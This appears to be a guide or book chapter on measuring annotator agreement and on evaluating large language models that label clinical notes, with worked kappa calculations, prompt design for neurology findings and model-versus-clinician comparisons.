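In Cohen's κ (kappa), p_e is the agreement expected by chance if two annotators each kept their own total for each label but assigned the labels to notes at random. For a present-or-absent label, p_e is the product of the shares of notes that the two annotators marked present, plus the product of the shares they marked absent. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

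Fleiss' κ starts with the share of annotator pairs who agree on each note. If two of three annotators mark a finding present and the third marks it absent, one pair in three agrees. Chance agreement is calculated by pooling all the annotators' labels, squaring each label's share of the total, and adding the squares. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) lists Fleiss' 1971 version among several extensions of κ to more than two annotators.

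Krippendorff's α (alpha) compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. With ordered categories, it can count confusing "mild" with "severe" as a larger disagreement than confusing "mild" with "moderate". *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses α partly because it allows for missing labels, which suits projects where each person reads only some of the notes. According to the manual for GATE, a text-annotation program, α differs only slightly from a pooled κ when the categories have no order.

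Precision, recall and F1 require a reference. A true positive (TP) is a finding marked in both the labeller's output and the reference, a false positive (FP) is one marked only in the labeller's output, and a false negative (FN) is one marked only in the reference. None of the three formulas counts notes where both labels are "absent", so agreement on easy absences cannot raise the score.

F1 can also measure agreement between two people, because it is the same whichever person's labels are the reference. In this use it is also called positive specific agreement. The blog post *F-measure* (2025) includes code showing that κ approaches F1 as the number of cases that both people mark as absent grows. This makes F1 useful when annotators highlight phrases, because the phrases that neither highlighted can't be counted. The GATE manual advises against κ for such tasks for the same reason.

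### Falls and hyperreflexia

In the multiple sclerosis study, the student marked falls in 11 of the 100 notes and the neurologist in 10, and they agreed on 97. The chance term is

p_e = 0.11 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.90 = 0.812

so κ = (0.97 − 0.812) ÷ (1 − 0.812) = 0.84, which is high.

For hyperreflexia, or overactive reflexes, they marked 1 note and 5 notes and agreed on 94. Here

p_e = 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.941

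and κ = (0.94 − 0.941) ÷ (1 − 0.941) = −0.02. Percent agreement fell by only three points, while κ went from nearly the top of its scale to just below zero.

The totals and the percent agreement are enough to work out how the labels overlapped. Two further categories make the pattern clearer.

| Category | Both present | Student only | Neurologist only | Both absent | Agreement | p_e | κ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
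| Falls | 9 | 2 | 1 | 88 | 97% | 0.812 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Weakness | 30 | 10 | 11 | 49 | 79% | 0.518 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Spasticity | 2 | 12 | 4 | 82 | 84% | 0.817 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Hyperreflexia | 0 | 1 | 5 | 94 | 94% | 0.941 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The annotators never marked hyperreflexia in the same note. Their 94% agreement comes entirely from notes in which neither marked it, and two people who marked the same number of notes at random would have agreed about as often.

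But κ is based on very little evidence here. If the student's one note had been among the neurologist's five, agreement would have been 96% and κ would have been 0.32, the highest value possible with totals of 1 and 5. Hier and colleagues advise caution with κ for rare categories. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had the same problem with α, which was negative for one of their rarest fields, an annotator's country of origin. They attributed this to the small number of positive cases rather than to real disagreement.

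That advice does not justify ignoring a poor κ. The two annotators do disagree about hyperreflexia, since six notes have a positive label from one of them and none has a positive label from both. But six notes are too few to show how often they would agree over the next thousand. A paper should print these counts beside κ so that readers can see both the disagreement and how few notes it is based on.

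κ can be high even when a label is rare. Falls were uncommon too, but κ was 0.84 because the annotators mostly picked the same notes. Di Eugenio and Glass, in *The Kappa Statistic*, discuss a second influence on κ, which they call bias, where one annotator uses a label more often than the other. The student marked spasticity in 14 notes and the neurologist in 6, which suggests that they had different rules in mind, and a clearer codebook entry might help. For weakness, their totals were almost identical, at 40 and 41, so comparing totals would not have shown that they disagreed on 21 notes.

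### A human baseline from neurology

*Inter-rater agreement for the annotation of neurologic signs and symptoms*, the 2023 highlighting study from the same neurology department, gives one estimate of how well trained people can be expected to agree. Its annotators were a senior neurologist, a pre-medical student and a third-year medical student. They first studied a list of neurological terms, then annotated 15 notes in three rounds of five, meeting after each round to go over their disagreements.

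Pairs of people agreed on which words to highlight with an average κ of 0.85. The average was 0.76 when one member of the pair was a small neural network that the team had trained on 11,000 labelled sentences. The study cites lower κ values, 0.40 to 0.70, for neurologists examining patients for signs such as weakness and sensory loss, so signs seem to be easier to find in a note than in a patient.

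The meetings had no clear effect on agreement. Average κ was 0.78 in the first round, 0.84 in the second and 0.81 in the third, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that human agreement on this task may have a ceiling at a κ of 0.80 to 0.90.

The evidence for a ceiling is weak. Each round used only five notes, different each time, so a harder batch could have hidden an improvement. The human pairs alone averaged 0.85, so the round averages seem to also include pairs with the neural network, which learned nothing from the meetings. The annotators had also trained before the first round. Discussion might do more for a team that starts with a vague codebook.

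A project needs its own human baseline, measured on its own categories and notes, because the figure of 0.85 can't serve as a target for other projects either. These annotators marked phrases line by line, and the software counted a line as agreement if both people left it blank. At least 1,340 of the 1,822 lines had nothing to mark. In the later study, which used whole notes and 17 categories, κ between the student and the neurologist ranged from −0.02 to 0.84.

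### Why the obvious comparison misleads

Papers often report a model's agreement with the adjudicated reference alongside the agreement between two annotators, but the two figures measure different things.

Suppose that every labeller, human or model, gets 10% of present-or-absent labels wrong, independently of the others, and that adjudication produces a perfect reference. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of labels. The model agrees with the reference on 90%. It appears to be eight percentage points better than the people, although it is equally accurate, because it is compared with a perfect reference while they are compared with each other.

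Scoring the annotators against the reference as well does not solve this, because they helped to make it, which gives them an advantage over a model. With two annotators and a yes-or-no label, each dispute is settled in favour of one of them, so their average agreement with the reference is exactly halfway between their agreement with each other and 100%. The student and the neurologist agreed on 90.3% of labels, so their average against the reference had to be 95.1%, however well or badly the neurologist adjudicated.

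For the multiple sclerosis labels, the choice of comparison affects how GPT-5.2 ranks against the two human annotators, a student and a neurologist. GPT-5.2 matched the reference on 93.8% of labels, which is higher than the annotators' 90.3% agreement with each other but lower than their 95.1% average agreement with the reference. It matched the student's original labels 89.8% of the time and the neurologist's 91.4% of the time, about as often as the annotators matched each other.

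Kunilovskaya and colleagues ran both comparisons for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. The model had 79.9% agreement with the adjudicated labels, just above the 79.2% between human annotators. Its agreement with the individual labels from before adjudication was 74.8%, clearly below the human figure. α was almost the same in both comparisons, at 0.606 and 0.602, and slightly above the 0.585 between human annotators. But α was averaged over all the fields, including some with hardly any positive cases, so its stability is not a strong reason to dismiss the drop in percentage agreement.

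With three or more annotators, researchers can make a better comparison by holding out one person at a time. They score that person and the model against the other annotators' labels, then repeat this for each annotator. The reference labels are still imperfect, but they are the same for the person and the model, and neither contributed to them.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test of whether a model is an acceptable substitute for recruiting another annotator like those already on the team. The test gives a yes-or-no result.

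1. Hold out one annotator. For each note, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the held-out person.
2. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus a margin, ε (epsilon). The margin allows for the model being cheaper.
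4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In an example with 100 notes, the model comes closer to the other annotators on 8, the held-out person comes closer on 12, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, the model scores 0.88 and the person scores 0.92. The model wins with a margin of 0.15, because the data make a true gap of 0.15 or more unlikely, but it does not win with a margin of 0.1, because 100 notes are too few to rule out a gap that size.

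So the result can depend on the margin ε, which the researcher chooses. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for untrained online workers. They reason that expert time is worth more, so it is acceptable for a model to be a little worse. In medicine, one could argue that the margin should be smaller for experts, because errors do more harm in work that needs an expert. They accept other margins if the researcher justifies them, and a clinical team should choose its margin before it sees the results.

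They tried the test on ten data sets with six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed when given the right prompt. On photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on colour, but the models struggled to judge asymmetry and irregular borders. A clinical team should test each category separately, since a model that passes on "falls" may still fail on "spasticity".

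#### Rare findings and small teams

The test needs at least three annotators who have labelled the same notes, and usually 50 to 100 notes. With two annotators, it only shows whether the model's labels match one annotator's more closely than the other annotator's do. Where there is one trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant that tests whether the model or a non-expert comes closer to the expert. A study with one neurologist and one student could use this variant, though one student is a small sample of non-experts.

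Rare findings are a more serious problem. In one of the ten data sets, annotators gave 89% of summaries the top score of 5 for factual consistency. A model that always answered 5 would tie on at least 89% of the summaries and pass. Similarly, a model that never marked hyperreflexia would agree with nearly every annotator on nearly every note. If 5 notes in 100 have the finding, the model can lose on only about 5 of the 100, and a margin of 0.2 allows far more losses than that.

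Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each note by the inverse of how common its majority label is. If 5 notes in 100 are positive, each positive note gets a weight of 20 and each negative note about 1.05. The two groups then count equally, and the model that never marks anything should fail. However, the weighting makes the results less precise. By their formula, the 100 weighted notes carry as much information as 19 unweighted ones, fewer than the 30 needed for the statistical test. Testing a rare finding properly therefore takes many more notes, or a sample chosen to contain more positive ones.

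A poor model can also pass the test if the annotators are weak, because when they often disagree with each other, the model may represent the group as well as any of them does. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the level of human agreement alongside the result, and to use a margin below 0.1 when agreement is low.

#### A successor for larger teams

In November 2026, Omar and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the original test, published a version that lets different people label different notes, as long as each note has at least three human labels. The program repeatedly draws a random sample of notes, takes three human labels for each, and calculates α. It then replaces one of each note's three labels with the model's and calculates α again. By default, the model may increase disagreement by up to a tenth, so if the human labels have an α of 0.70, α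 can fall to 0.67 with the model's labels included. The model passes if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of the samples.

Omar and colleagues checked the new test in simulations where they knew the right answers. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the models that were better than the human annotators, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the models that were worse. When the new test and the 2025 test wrongly accepted models at the same rate, the new test accepted more of the better models. These simulations used four possible labels, and the test needs more items when labels are only present or absent.

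One real data set of small photographs also came with known answers. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt tested on it, nine were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the other 36 did. Across 20 data sets, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 pairings with the standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The outcome depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on judging opinions in restaurant reviews, and none passed on a task about loneliness with a human α of 0.90.

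A model can fail the test even when human agreement is high, and a pass is meaningless when agreement is very low. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Hyperreflexia would not qualify, because the κ between the student and the neurologist was −0.02. The team would first have to find more notes that mention it and make sure its annotators can agree on them.

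## Writing the prompt and choosing the model

Once a team has a codebook and reference labels, it can write the prompt. Most of the prompt comes from the codebook. The rest specifies the reply format, so that a program can turn thousands of replies into a table.

### A prompt for falls, part by part

The prompt built here labels one item, falls, in notes like the invented one from the neurology clinic. It opens with the task.

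> Read the clinic note below and decide whether it records that the patient has fallen. Use only the text of the note.

A vaguer task, such as "extract falls", doesn't specify whether the model should list every mention or give one answer for the whole note. Many prompts open with a role, such as "You are a medical information extraction specialist", but this seems to have little effect. In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model from Alibaba, to label 16 items in Dutch emergency reports on abdominal pain. On 100 reports, they added one element at a time to a bare prompt. Adding the role changed accuracy by two percentage points or less for 13 of the 15 items they tried it on. For one of the other two, pain that moves to the lower right of the abdomen (a classic sign of appendicitis),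 accuracy fell from 91% to 74%.

The definitions come next.

> **Present:** the writer describes at least one fall by the patient, at any date and in any words.
> **Absent:** the writer states that the patient has not fallen.
> **Not mentioned:** the writer does neither.

If the prompt doesn't define a label such as "fall", the model uses the word's usual meaning. Wihl, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports*, ran the same prompt with and without their annotators' guideline, which covered ten findings in German reports of brain scans. On 100 reports that they had not used to write the guideline, adding it raised GPT-4o's precision from 0.83 to 0.95, while recall stayed at about 0.98. With a different randomness setting, precision rose from 0.86 to 0.93, and the difference in the labels was not statistically significant. Some of the guideline's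 rules are conventions that a reader could not guess, such as not counting "plaques" as a narrowed artery and counting a score below 10 on a standard stroke scale as a visible infarct. The guideline therefore helped partly by telling the model what the reference labels meant, which a new human annotator also needs to know.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses an "unknown" option instead of "not mentioned" for information that is absent or inconclusive.

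Rules for doubtful cases follow the definitions.

> Fall risk, fall precautions, a relative's fall and a stumble without a fall do not count. "GLF" means ground-level fall and counts.

Schipper and colleagues improved accuracy most by adding rules of this kind, lists of local abbreviations and short explanations to the prompt. Dutch emergency doctors, for example, write "N+ V−" for nausea without vomiting. With the bare prompt, the model labelled nausea correctly in 76% of reports. Added separately, a rule to ignore vomiting raised accuracy to 80%, the abbreviations to 84% and an explanation of the notation to 88%. The final prompt combined all three, and accuracy reached 95%.

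Adding rules to a prompt can lower accuracy. One added restriction cut accuracy on the moving pain from 91% to 77%. The model also did not always follow the rules. Schipper and colleagues instructed it to answer "not reported" unless the report described how the pain began, but it sometimes inferred "acute" or "gradual" from the context, and their best prompt reached only 67% on that item in the final test. Each rule therefore needs its own test. Hier and colleagues suggest trying a rule that forbids the model to infer a symptom from a drug alone.

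Examples are optional, since they do not reliably improve labels. They are most useful for showing how a rule applies to an awkward case.

> Note: "Nearly went down in the shower but caught the rail. No falls." Label: absent.

Any examples in the prompt should cover every label, because early models rarely used labels missing from the examples. *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives*, a study protocol, allows up to five examples, chosen to cover different clinical situations and writing styles. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) instead uses a program to retrieve labelled examples for each new text.

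The prompt then asks for evidence.

> First copy the exact words that support your answer. If there are none, leave the quotation empty. Then give the label.

The order matters because each word of a model's reply depends on the words before it, so a quotation written after the label can justify it but not influence it. The pain protocol, which has no results yet, puts the quotation first to reduce invented findings. Quotations also save time later, because a person can judge one in seconds and a program can check that the words appear in the note. Hier and colleagues added an optional warning field in which the model could flag an ambiguous note.

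Last comes the output format.

> Reply with one JSON object and nothing else. Use only the three labels above.

JSON is a plain-text format that pairs the name of each field with its value. For the invented clinic note, a correct reply would be:

```
{"evidence": "Caught her foot on a kerb in March and came down on her left wrist",
 "fall": "present"}
```

Without a fixed format, the model might reply that the patient "seems to have had a fall", and somebody would have to write more code to interpret that. The prompts in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) forbid any comment outside the JSON. Some providers' software can also force replies into a given structure, and Hier and colleagues used this feature with GPT-5.2. It guarantees that the label is one of the permitted values, but the label can still be wrong.

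When the list of categories is long, a team has to decide whether the model should return all of them. The retrieval study prompted the model to leave out any category without evidence. This keeps replies short, but the team can't tell whether the model found no evidence for a missing category or skipped it. Requiring a value for every category avoids this ambiguity.

### One category at a time, or all at once

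Schipper and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each of their 16 items, while Hier and colleagues asked for all 17 categories in one request. Labelling 100 notes for 17 categories takes 1,700 requests with the first approach and 100 with the second. Since every request contains the whole note, the difference in cost can be large.

Separate prompts are easier to maintain because a team can rewrite the rules for "gait impairment" without affecting the "falls" labels. In a combined prompt, a change to one rule can alter any of the labels. Neither team tried both approaches, so their results cannot show which gives better labels. A reasonable compromise is to start with one combined prompt and move the worst-performing categories into their own prompts.

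The prompt can also include the whole note or only part of it. The whole note preserves context, such as a heading that shows a symptom belongs to the family history. Selecting passages by the keyword "fall" would miss the sentence about the kerb. Telling the model which section to use can also reduce accuracy. When Schipper and colleagues did this, accuracy on whether complaints were getting better or worse fell from 88% to 74%. Selection is unavoidable when a patient's record runs to hundreds of notes, but a single clinic note fits easily in a current model's context window.

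### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers, helps with mathematics, but it lowered most models' scores on clinical text in the largest comparison. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, with and without an instruction to reason first. With the instruction, average scores fell for 82 of the models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. Among the 13 models that improved, the largest gain was 2.2 points.

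Losses were larger for weaker models and longer reasoning, and smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the text. This is a correlation, but it fits with having the model quote the note instead of discussing it at length.

This result is weaker evidence for a team choosing a model now. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the instruction to reason gave no guidance on what to reason about. The 87 tasks also included summarising and answering questions, which Wu and colleagues scored by overlap in wording with a reference answer. Many newer models reason before replying without being told to, though DeepSeek-R1, an early model of this kind, also lost 2.1 points when given the instruction.

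Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested step-by-step reasoning and self-review for extracting data from published trials with three models from 2024. Neither method changed accuracy on facts about each trial's design and patients by more than about 3.5 percentage points. For the trials' results, self-review raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's share of correct entries from 28% to 63%, but that model had started far behind the other two. Self-review also made processing take about twice as long or longer in most cases.

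In *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025), the model sometimes reasoned correctly but then gave a wrong final answer. The model also had to put a marker on each side of its final answer, so that a program would not pick up a label from the reasoning. A team can label its development notes without reasoning, label the same notes with it, and keep reasoning only if the labels improve enough to justify the cost.

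### Temperature and access

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each word is. At 0, the model always or almost always picks the most likely word. Temperature appears to have little effect on accuracy. In the stroke study, the largest change in GPT-4o's precision was from 0.86 at temperature 0 to 0.83 at temperature 1. Hier and colleagues tried three temperatures on ten notes and got F1 scores of 0.59, 0.64 and 0.61, with the best score at the middle temperature, but ten notes are too few to rank the temperatures. Changing the length of the rules and definitions made similarly modest differences on these notes. Temperature is usually set to 0 because this makes a run easier to repeat, although some models do not let the user change it.

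With a programming interface, a program sends each request, and the researcher can fix the temperature and name a dated version of the model, which a chat window usually does not allow. Oami and colleagues uploaded each trial report by hand to the companies' websites and did not control the version or the temperature, so nobody can repeat their runs exactly. Earlier messages in a chat can also affect later answers. A chat window is good enough for testing a prompt on invented notes, but the study itself should use the programming interface, with one note per request.

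### Three wordings and two models

Two careful people can turn the same codebook into quite different prompts. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, measured how much that changes the labels. The notes were discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a large American hospital data set. Murin wrote three prompts for one list of items:

- a detailed description of the task in prose
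- an evidence-first version, in which the model finds the relevant text for each item before choosing a value
- a questionnaire with a separate question for each item

Each prompt covered 17 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient lives alone or had kidney failure during the stay, and allowed "not documented" as a third answer. The model also chose the main reason for admission from 47 options. Murin ran all three prompts on two sizes of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, at temperature 0 and no reasoning. The main comparison of the two models used the same 1,500 notes.

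| Agreement between wordings | Small model (GPT-5.4 nano) | Full GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median κ on the three-value facts | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Median κ after merging "no" with "not documented" | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Notes given a different main admission reason | 26% to 32% | 11% to 12% |

The medians were nearly identical, at 0.69 and 0.68, but κ differed widely for some individual facts. With the full model, it was 42 points higher for cognitive impairment and 40 points lower for kidney failure.

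In a larger set of 6,500 notes labelled by the small model, 68.6% of the disagreements between prompt wordings were between "no" and "not documented", so they disappeared when Murin merged the two values. Only 1.9% were direct contradictions between "yes" and "no". Merging any two labels removes the disagreements between them, so some improvement was certain, but its size shows that labels from different wordings mostly agreed on whether the summary recorded a problem and often disagreed on whether the doctor had ruled it out.

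One reason may be that the prompts, which Murin prints in full, differ in their labelling rules as well as their style. For a patient with delirium but no known dementia, the prose prompt requires "no" under cognitive impairment. The evidence-first prompt allows either "no" or "not documented", and the questionnaire reserves "no" for explicit statements such as "no history of dementia". Cognitive impairment was one of the facts on which merging helped most. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording therefore comes from these different rules, which a more exact codebook would have prevented.

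Agreement between prompts by different authors could well be lower. The questionnaire kept diverging from the other two prompts, so Murin used an automated procedure to rewrite it before the main comparison. This cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75.

Murin suggests that studies that need to keep the two values apart include a separate item on whether the note covers the topic. No one has tested whether a prompt with only two values would agree as well as the merged labels.

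Changing the model affected the labels more than changing the prompt's wording. Given the same prompt, the small and full models chose different main admission reasons in 46% to 48% of notes. Rewording the prompt for the full model changed the main reason in about one note in eight. Vague categories such as "other" made up 44% of the reasons assigned by the small model and 26% of those assigned by the full model. The two models differ greatly in size, so replacing one full-size model with another might change fewer labels. Murin advises researchers to keep to one exact model version and to repeat the comparison whenever they change it.

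None of these figures measures correctness, because Murin had no human labels. The labels from three wordings can agree because the model makes the same mistake each time, and they can differ on a note that people would also dispute. It is also unknown whether the full model's more specific admission reasons are more accurate. A low κ between wordings is still a useful warning that another researcher with the same codebook might have produced different data, and computing it takes no annotator time.

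### A cloud model or one inside the hospital

The strongest models usually run on a company's servers, so using them means sending patients' notes outside the hospital. Removing names and dates reduces the privacy risk but can leave identifying details in the description of the patient's history. Whether a hospital may send notes depends on its contracts, the law and the terms on which it holds the data.

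There are two common solutions, and *MedError* used both. It ran OpenAI models in a Microsoft cloud environment set up to meet the rules for patient data, and ran Meta's Llama models on local machines. Local models can run without a data centre. Schipper and colleagues chose theirs to fit on a laptop with 12 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Small local models have tended to give worse labels. Hier and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 the same definitions and output format, and Llama's average F1 across the 17 categories was 0.69, against 0.80 for GPT-5.2. Most of the difference was in precision, because Llama more often marked findings that were not in the reference. In the stroke study, GPT-4o also did better than Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the 8B model. Both Llama models date from 2024, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

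A local model has a clear scientific advantage because nobody else can withdraw or update it. That may matter more than a few points of F1 to a registry that labels notes every year for a decade. It makes sense to score a local model first and consider a cloud model only if the local labels are not good enough for the study.

### Developing the prompt without fooling oneself

People improve a prompt by reading the model's mistakes and adding rules to prevent them. After enough rounds, some of the rules fit quirks of the notes used to write them, and the score on those notes no longer predicts the score on other notes. This is overfitting, and it can happen even without training the model.

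In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether listings from two online shops described the same product. The model often missed pairs that shared a product code, so Shrestha told it to give codes priority and added two worked examples. In a trial on 67 known errors and 50 control pairs, the revised prompt fixed 28 errors and broke only one control. But on all 2,194 pairs, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.914 because the model rejected more true matches.

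The problem was predictable. In the full set, the original prompt was wrong on 108 pairs and right on 2,086. The new prompt broke one control in 50, and at that rate it would spoil about 42 correct answers, more than the 28 errors it had repaired. It actually made about 68 more errors in total than the original. Errors made up more than half of the trial sample but only 5% of the full set, and 50 controls were too few to measure a small rate of damage. This example comes from shopping listings, but a team labelling clinical notes will make the same miscalculation if it tests a new rule only on the notes it got wrong.

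Splitting the human-labelled notes into development and test sets before anyone writes a prompt helps keep the test fair. The team uses the development notes to draft rules, choose examples and compare models. These notes should include a random sample as well as the known errors. Nobody looks at the test notes until the prompt is final. All notes from the same patient belong in the same set, because doctors copy text from one note to the next. Worked examples in the prompt must also come from outside the test notes, as they did in the Finnish study.

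Schipper and colleagues developed their prompts on 100 reports and tested them on another 236. The new prompt for nausea also improved results on the test reports, raising accuracy from 82% to 94%. For frequent urination, which only 6% of patients had, the new prompt raised recall from 50% to 100% on the development reports, but only from 57% to 86% on the test reports. Average accuracy across all items rose only from 91.0% to 92.9% in the test, although revising the prompts took a good deal of work.

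Murin used separate sets of notes for drafting, refining and a single final check, and made no changes after that check. Median κ was 0.70 on both the refinement notes and the final-check notes, which is a good sign that the revisions had not merely fitted the refinement notes.

Before the test, the team should freeze everything that can change a label: the prompt and its examples, the model's version and settings, and the code that reads the replies. If the team revises the prompt because of a disappointing score, the test notes become development notes, and the team needs new notes for a fair second test.

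### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some requests produce no usable label. A reply may stop halfway, contain broken JSON or use a label not on the list. A model may also refuse, perhaps because a note describes suicide or abuse. These failures differ from the label "not mentioned", which is a finding about the note.

Teams handle invalid replies differently. Murin excluded replies that failed an automatic check of their structure and values. Schipper and colleagues deleted answers outside the permitted options and recorded the item as "not reported", even when the model had copied an accurate term from the report. They wanted to imitate daily practice, where nobody would have time to correct replies by hand.

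Excluding notes for which the model gives no usable answer can hide errors, and so can recoding them as "absent". Suppose that 40 of 200 test notes record a fall, and the model gives no usable answer for 10 notes, 6 of which record one. Among the other 190 notes, it finds 32 of the 34 falls. Excluding the failures gives a recall of 94%, but the model has found only 32 of all 40 falls, or 80%. Recoding the failures as "absent" gives the correct recall of 80%, but it also credits the model with four correct labels it never gave, and the finished data would show six patients who fell as not having fallen.

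The fairest main score counts every failure to return a usable label as an error, whatever the reference label. The team should report the score on usable replies beside it. It may allow one automatic retry if it sets that rule before the test and keeps it for the full study. It should also report how many failures remain and for which kinds of note, because failures concentrated in long or distressing notes remove the sickest patients from the data. Where the model failed, the label in the study's data table should stay blank until a person has read the note.

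## How models compare with trained annotators

A fair comparison gives trained annotators and a model the same notes and definitions, then scores both against the same reference. Most studies score only the model and treat one set of human labels as correct. This shows how often the model agrees with those labels, but not whether another annotator would agree with them more often.

### GPT-5.2 and two people on 100 neurology notes

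The multiple sclerosis study that Hier and colleagues published in May 2026 scored its human annotators as well as the models. They drew 100 progress notes at random from 4,617 written at a Chicago university hospital, all longer than 600 words. A pre-medical student, a senior neurologist, GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B each labelled the notes for the same 17 findings, using the same definitions.

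| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologist | 0.920 | 0.776 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.734 | 0.921 | 0.801 |
| Student | 0.779 | 0.797 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.599 | 0.852 | 0.690 |

Each figure is an average over the 17 findings. GPT-5.2's F1 score is between the student's and the neurologist's. It found 92% of the findings in the reference, compared with 78% for the neurologist, but about a quarter of the findings it marked were not in the reference, compared with 8% for the neurologist.

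The totals that Hier and colleagues print are enough to work out the number of mistakes. Of the 1,700 reference labels, 284 are "present".

| Labeller | Findings marked present | Marked but not in the reference | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologist | 242 | 15 | 57 |
| Student | 279 | 44 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 345 | 83 | 22 |

GPT-5.2 marks more findings and misses fewer, but it also makes the most mistakes in total, with 105 compared with the student's 93 and the neurologist's 72. It still has a higher average F1 than the student because that average gives rare findings as much weight as common ones. When the 17 findings are pooled, the student and GPT-5.2 both have an F1 of 0.83, and the neurologist has 0.86. The difference between the student and the model is too small to rank them, since it disappears when the averaging method changes.

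Hier and colleagues suggest that people miss findings because keeping 17 categories in mind through a long note is tiring, and a model does not tire. This explanation fits the neurologist's mistakes, most of which were omissions, better than the student's, about half of which were.

GPT-5.2's extra marks were concentrated in a few categories. It marked pain in 42 notes, compared with 26 for the student and 27 for the neurologist, and psychiatric symptoms in 29, compared with 15 and 13. All three marked weakness in 40 or 41 notes. Many notes mention pain or low mood in passing, so a reader has to decide how much is enough for a label, and GPT-5.2 seems to have required less. Some of the extra marks were probably right, as Hier and colleagues concluded when they reviewed the disputed labels.

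The neurologist also adjudicated the disputes, so the κ values between pairs of labellers, which don't use the reference, are a safer guide than these scores. GPT-5.2 agreed with the neurologist more closely than the student did on 12 of the 17 findings. For spasticity, κ with the neurologist was 0.52 for the model and 0.13 for the student. The student was closer on falls (0.84 against 0.66), tremor, pain, psychiatric symptoms and, very slightly, difficulty swallowing. This comparison is the study's most useful result for a team that would otherwise hire a student to do a neurologist's reading, though it rests on one student and one hospital.

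Llama 3.1 8B showed the same tendency more strongly. It missed fewer findings than either human annotator, but about four in ten of the findings it marked were not in the reference.

### Lung specialists, a physicist and junior radiologists

Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, compared models with more senior readers. Three specialists in interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs, answered ten yes-or-no questions about the latest clinic notes of 100 Stanford patients. Twelve models answered the same questions under the same rules. The specialists then met and agreed on a final answer to each question without seeing the models' answers.

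The specialists averaged 96.2% against those final answers, and the best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 97.5%. OpenAI released that model in August 2025, and a hospital can run it on its own computers. Seven of the twelve models did not differ significantly from the specialists. The other five did worse, and the weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 70.2%.

The specialists had an advantage because they had made the reference, so it is impressive that several models did about as well. The models had a smaller advantage, because one specialist had refined the rules by testing them on GPT-4o until it answered every question about ten practice notes correctly. The rules therefore suited models, but the specialists had to follow them too. Some of the specialists' errors came from not following the rules, and others from missing a detail in a long note. The study cannot show that people and models are equally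 accurate, since the 95% confidence interval for the specialists' average ran from 92.3% to 100%.

Some questions were harder than others for both the models and the specialists. Nearly every model was almost perfect at identifying whether the patient had sarcoidosis, which doctors usually confirm with a biopsy and state plainly. Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 90% on whether breathing symptoms had got worse. Notes often recorded more coughing in the history and then called the patient "clinically stable" in the plan, partly because doctors had carried text forward from earlier visits. The specialists also disagreed more on this question.

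Chen and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 92.0% compared with 95.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed 20% of the "yes" answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 9%, so not all models tend to mark too much.

*Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* (Hoxha, Savjani and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama 3.3 70B, a medical physicist and a radiation oncologist against a reference that none of them helped to make, which is rare. For each of 52 consultation notes, all three identified the part of the body that was to have radiotherapy. The researchers checked the answers against the treatment the patient later received, giving half credit for partly correct answers.

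| Reader | Fully correct | Partly correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncologist | 49 | 3 | 97.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 8 | 92.3% |
| Medical physicist | 43 | 9 | 91.3% |

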